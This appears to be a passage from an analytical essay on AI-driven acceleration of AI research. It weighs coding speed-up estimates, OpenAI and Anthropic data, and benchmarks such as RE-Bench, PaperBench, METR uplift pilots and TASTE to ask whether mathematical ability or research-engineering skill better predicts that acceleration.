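| *σ* | Coding speed-up per hour (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

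If code is useful only alongside other work, people will write eight times as much only if writing it has become extremely quick, which leaves them a lot of time for other things. If code can replace other work, they spend more hours writing it, so a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel when output has risen eightfold. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence, and the estimate would be less stable for a very different increase.

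The increase in useful code is less certain. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase at Anthropic is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusted for the possibility that AI might speed up unimportant code more than important code. Both adjustments together lower the researcher speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write programs they would not have thought worth writing by hand, or use AI because they enjoy it. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR thought he had put too much weight on a single measurement.

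Kwa converted the speed-up of researchers into a speed-up of research with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires a researcher speed-up of 3.52. Kwa's central estimate is far below Cotra's figure of ten, but his covers only coding agents in the spring, whereas hers covers all help from AI in the autumn and depends on a doubling that METR's data do not firmly establish.

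In Kwa's model, mathematics belongs to the half of the work that he assumed AI had not sped up. If mathematics made up a fifth of that half and became ten times as fast, the half would go 1.22 times as fast overall, assuming the mix of work stayed the same. The researcher speed-up would rise from 2.83 to 3.12, so an eightfold increase in code contributes much more than a tenfold increase in the speed of mathematics.

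### Did mathematics come first?

At Anthropic, AI research appears to have sped up before Claude improved in mathematics. One might expect the opposite order if mathematical ability were what speeds up the research. Most generations of Claude were weaker in mathematics, and stronger in software, than their general scores predicted. The gap in mathematics had nearly closed by May 2026, and Claude models took the lead there in the middle of the year.

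By then researchers were already producing much more code. According to Kwa, output per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Progress on the AECI also sped up in October 2025, so the acceleration began without a lead in mathematics.

Mathematical ability may still have mattered despite this order. Claude was improving at mathematics throughout, even while it trailed its rivals, and researchers might have needed a certain level of ability rather than a lead. METR also thinks that AI became the main cause of the acceleration only after late 2025, when Claude was catching up in mathematics, so that improvement could have contributed to the later stage.

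Cause and effect may also run the other way, with faster research producing models that are better at everything, including mathematics. The Epoch index includes mathematics benchmarks. If Anthropic's version does too, a company that catches up in mathematics will appear to be progressing faster overall, whether or not AI has sped up its research.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because its strengths are close to the opposite of Anthropic's. It has led in mathematics for much of the period, and GPT-6 Astra set the record in September. In November, OpenAI published a second report called *Research acceleration* (2026), with data on researchers' time, code, experiments and its scores on its own version of the ECI. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the data as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since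 July, and code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

A shortage of computing power would explain this pattern well, because agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes but the experiment still has to wait for chips. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of what researchers learn. Researchers may be running larger or better-designed experiments, and agents may be catching faulty ones before they start. The comparison gives no sign that leading in mathematics removes the bottleneck, but it can't settle the question because it covers only two companies, with different chips, staff and ways of counting.

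### Direct tests of research engineering

Some benchmarks test AI research itself. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR gave AI agents and human experts seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing its result. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

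FrontierMath appeared in the same month, and the leading models of the time scored below 2% on it. They were already beating experts on short research engineering tasks, so anyone who judged them by research mathematics would have underestimated how much they could help with such work. The agents could quickly test many small changes and keep the ones that worked, while people gained more from extra time.

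*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tested agents on longer work by having them reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%. Reproducing a paper is closer to a real project, but the original researchers had already chosen the idea and shown that it worked.

In November 2026, METR tried to measure how much a model helps a person, rather than how well it works alone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

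Random assignment between models avoids the problem that spoiled METR's trial with programmers, because nobody has to work without AI. But the result compares one model with another, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also had a clear goal and a number to improve. If work like this takes half of a researcher's time and the rest takes as long as before, the switch to Fable 5 would speed up labour by a factor of 1.29 and, with fixed computing power, progress by a factor of about 1.13.

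Such tests are getting harder to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. METR has timed people doing tasks to learn how long they take. If ten people each do an eight-hour task, that takes 80 hours of work, but a month-long task takes about 1,600, close to a year of one person's working time. Models can now do so much that the update needed far longer tasks than before, and METR had to estimate how long people would take to do them.

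METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, which no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential.

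### Research taste

Epoch AI suggested that solving open problems in mathematics might correlate with research taste, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests more directly. In each of its 92 questions, a model must pick which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With 92 questions, the standard error of a 60% score is

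√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

or about five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have been little better than a coin toss. It is also easier for one of several models to do well by luck than for a single model chosen in advance. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

Three months later, Sarah Wang ran the test again with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026). Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored a few points below it. Astra's score is consistent with guessing, since a model that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% most of the time. Astra's maker leads the field in research mathematics, but Astra's choice of proposals shows no sign of that strength.

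Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, because experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. A model with unusual but better judgement would lose marks. A fairer test would compare predictions with the results of the research, although that would take months or years for each proposal.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how far AI can get without good research taste. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

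The agents had a score that showed whether each method worked, and small models are cheap to train, so they could try even poor ideas. Suppose one idea in 20 works, but a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work one time in ten. With ten experiments, that researcher has a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for someone who picks at random. With 100 experiments, both are almost certain to succeed, and taste saves only time and money.

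Experiments on the largest models are too expensive to repeat 100 times, so a company with a limited supply of chips has to choose them carefully. Poor judgment about which experiments to run therefore matters most where computing power is scarcest. Like AI's success in mathematics, the agents' success relied on many attempts and a reliable way to check them.

### Which score predicts research better?

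A test of research engineering should predict how well a model can help with AI research better than a mathematics benchmark does, because it includes more of the same work, such as reading unfamiliar code, running experiments in limited time and deciding what noisy results mean. Neither kind of test covers choosing a research direction, though TASTE and METR's judgement tasks come closer.

Nobody has yet shown how large the difference is. Fable 5 helped people more than Opus 4.6 did, but newer models tend to be better at mathematics, programming and nearly everything else, so almost any benchmark would have predicted that result. To compare how well benchmarks predict this help, researchers need models of about the same age with different strengths. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 would suit, since Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. METR could repeat its experiment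 with those two models, adding a task that requires a derivation and one that requires choosing which experiment to run. If people using Fable 5.1 did better on everything except the derivation, a mathematics score would be a poor guide to most research work.
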